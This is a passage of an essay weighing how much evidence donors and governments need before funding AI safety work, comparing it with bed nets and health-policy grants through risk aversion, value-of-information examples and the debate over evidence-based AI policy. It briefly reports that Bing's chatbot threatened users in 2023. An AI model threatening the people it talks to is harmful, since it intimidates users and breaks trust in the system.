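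Readers can see which assumptions drive the result, which is an advantage over informal judgement, but those assumptions are still uncertain. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* warns that small changes in how it divides extinction risk among AI, biological and nuclear threats can redirect much of the money. Giving any weight to benefits more than 500 years away can also make a large difference, though some of the 14 worldviews give them none.

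### Avoiding wasted effort

Some donors would accept a lower expected benefit to be more confident of achieving something. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* starts with a choice between a 99% chance of saving 10 people and a 1% chance of saving 1,200. The second option has the higher expected value, at 12 lives against 9.9, but many people would choose the first.

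Caution can also favour AI safety work. A donor who mainly wants to avoid the worst futures has a reason to fund protection against catastrophe, even if that protection will probably prove unnecessary. Caution favours bed nets when donors worry that their own gift will achieve nothing or do harm, or when they distrust uncertain probabilities.

Rethink Priorities scored several projects in powers of ten per $1,000, so a score of 1 means a benefit of 10 to 100 units and −5 means harm of more than 100,000. The scores are comparable only within a column. The existential-risk projects are hypothetical, and the scores assume that their effects last 10,000 to 100,000 years:

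| Project | Expected value | Moderate aversion to achieving nothing or doing harm | Strong aversion to uncertain probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lobbying for road safety laws | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower-risk existential-risk project | 4 | −3 | 4 |
| Higher-risk existential-risk project | 5 | −5 | −5 |

The negative scores arise because the projects might backfire, and a risk-averse donor gives that possibility extra weight. Even mild risk aversion can rule them out. For example, a donor might pass up certainly saving 10 people for a chance of saving 1,000 only if that chance were at least 3%, whereas a donor maximizing expected value would require just 1%. Under one of the models, the more cautious donor would reject every existential-risk project Rethink Priorities considered.

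This bar protects donors from unlikely bets with exaggerated payoffs, but it can lead a group of donors to do less good. Suppose 1,000 donors can each save one life for certain or take an independent 10% chance of saving 20. Together they would save 1,000 people if they all chose the certain option, but about 2,000 on average, and almost certainly more than 1,400, if they all took the chance. This averaging doesn't help AI donors because their bets are not independent.

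Caution can also be a reason to split a donation, as *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving* shows. If two charities each have an independent 50% chance of success, dividing the money between them raises the chance of doing some good from 50% to 75%.

### Three grants under six bars

The table below applies each bar to malaria nets, to advice for a health ministry like Results for Development's work in Tanzania, and to a hypothetical group that develops ways to make AI models safer:

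| Bar | Malaria nets | Advice to a health ministry | AI safety research group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials of the final outcome | Pass: trials counted child deaths | Fail: no trial tested whether the advice saved lives | Fail: nobody can run such a trial |
| Trials where feasible, best evidence elsewhere | Pass: trials, plus recent surveys | Depends on whether the charity chose a fair comparison in advance | Depends on whether it runs controlled experiments that outsiders can check |
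| Expected value after discounting | Pass: the best estimates exceed GiveWell's threshold | Depends: in Tanzania, the forecast was 5 times the benchmark, the later estimate was 9, and the threshold is now 6 | Depends: to match nets, $1 billion must cut extinction risk by 1 in 40,000 |
| Hits-based giving | Pass: safe grants qualify if their expected value is high | Depends on whether a success would make up for similar grants that fail | Pass, if it has a clear goal, a strong team and an acceptable worst case |
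| Dividing money between worldviews | Pass: a strong use of the health share | Depends on what else the health share could fund | Depends on what else the catastrophic-risk share could fund |
| Avoiding wasted effort | Pass: very likely to help someone | Depends: a road safety campaign with a 24% chance of success lost at least half its value | Fail, unless the donor is only slightly risk-averse and the group is unlikely to do harm |

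Like the AI group, the ministry grant does not meet the strictest standard of evidence, even though it involves a routine treatment for a common disease. A donor who applies that standard consistently has to rule out funding much global health policy work as well as AI safety work.

### When to pay for a study first

Donors can also pay for better evidence before making the main grant. A study is worth paying for only if its result could change the decision, and if the better decision is worth more than the study's cost and the delay.

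Suppose a donor has $10 million, which would save 2,000 lives if spent on bed nets. A speculative project using the same money would save the equivalent of 5,000 lives if it works and none if it doesn't, and the donor thinks it has a 30% chance of working. Its expected value is 1,500 lives, so without more information the donor should buy bed nets.

Now suppose a $1 million study would reveal for certain whether the project works. The donor would then put the remaining $9 million into whichever option is better:

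0.9 × (0.3 × 5,000 + 0.7 × 2,000) = 2,610 lives

The study adds 610 expected lives and would be worth buying for up to about $3.1 million. If it gives the right answer only 80% of the time, the total falls to about 2,200 lives. If it is right less than about 71% of the time, the donor should skip it.

A deadline can change the answer. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the project will be useless by the time the study ends, in which case the donor buys nets with the money that is left. The last two rows show a more optimistic donor, who gives the project a 50% chance of working:

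| Chance the project works | Chance the study ends too late | Nets now | Project now | Study first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 2,000 | 1,500 | 2,610 |
| 30% | 80% | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,962 |
| 50% | 0% | 2,000 | 2,500 | 3,150 |
| 50% | 80% | 2,000 | 2,500 | 2,070 |

Both donors should pay for the study if there is no deadline. If the deadline is short, they should act immediately, the pessimist by buying nets and the optimist by funding the project. Expecting powerful AI soon is therefore a reason for donors to act on their current beliefs, which may not justify funding AI safety work.

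In practice, a study of an AI safety group could test only the early steps, such as whether its technique works on larger models. The results are worth paying for if the donor mostly doubts those steps. If the donor mainly doubts whether the technique would matter in a real crisis, even a perfect study might not change the decision.

### Acting early or waiting

Governments face the same choice when they regulate AI. The International AI Safety Report calls it the "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, their measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, society may be unprepared, or it may be too late to prevent the harm. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes the report as the best available synthesis of evidence for AI policy, but argues that researchers still lack a process for reaching consensus on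 it.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding too much evidence can prevent governments from getting it. Companies hold much of the relevant information and have little reason to publish what makes them look bad. For example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, and the company never published a report on what went wrong. Evidence may therefore be missing partly because companies haven't disclosed it.

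Casper and colleagues also point out that tobacco companies used calls for more research to delay regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called a demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay".

The tobacco case supports a narrower conclusion than Casper and colleagues draw from it. By the mid-1960s researchers already had strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, so the industry was denying a harm that had happened to many people. The case shows that people can call for more evidence in bad faith, but not that governments should act when the evidence really is thin. Damage to the ozone layer, which Casper and colleagues also mention, is a closer parallel to AI because scientists predicted it before anyone detected it.

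Their proposal depends on distinguishing substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how developers go about it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list 15 goals, including registering the most advanced models, assessing their risks and reporting serious incidents. By their count, the European Union fully met nine of these in February 2025, and the United Kingdom met one.

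They argue that most of these rules would cost little, and that the main downside of registration is some unnecessary paperwork. This is plausible for registration, but they don't measure the costs, and independent risk assessments would take much more work. Companies might also learn to produce reassuring documents.

The other side of the dispute is closer to this position than the slogans suggest. In 2024 Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues criticised that article for vague recommendations and for leaving out the industry ties of five of its authors. But the California report, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in the month he vetoed a major AI safety bill, recommends "evidence-generating policy". Like Casper and colleagues, it supports more disclosure by developers,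 independent assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. It also explicitly rejects counting only observed harms as evidence.

Both sides therefore support rules that produce information and accept that stricter limits on developers need more justification. Casper and colleagues worry more about companies using uncertainty to delay action, while Bommasani and colleagues put more weight on balancing risks against the benefits of innovation. Neither work specifies how much evidence would justify banning a model.

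### Double standards in both directions

Critics sometimes reject AI safety work because it lacks randomized trials, while accepting health grants that lack them too. For example, GiveWell's grants for drug supplies in Tanzania and deworming support in India had no randomized control group. Anyone who insists on trials for AI safety work should reject these grants as well.

A defender of the health grants can reply that doctors already knew the drugs worked, while nobody knows whether any AI safety technique would prevent a catastrophe. That is a good reason to discount AI grants more heavily, but it doesn't justify requiring trials for AI grants alone.

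Supporters of AI safety can be too lenient when they treat the size of the danger as a reason to ask fewer questions. Higher stakes mean a grant can be worth funding at a lower probability of success, but they provide no evidence about how likely the grant is to succeed.

Larger programmes also justify spending more on evidence. In the earlier example, the $1 million study took a tenth of the budget and had to be right at least 71% of the time. For a $100 million programme with the same odds and returns, the same study would take 1% of the budget and need to be right only about 62% of the time.

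A funder can justifiably skip a study beforehand when the deadline is short. Coefficient Giving once took a grant from proposal to approval in three days. Its staff forecast how likely grants are to succeed and track those forecasts over time. Publishing the forecasts and results for large AI grants, as GiveWell does for many of its health grants, would let outsiders check the funder's judgement without delaying decisions.
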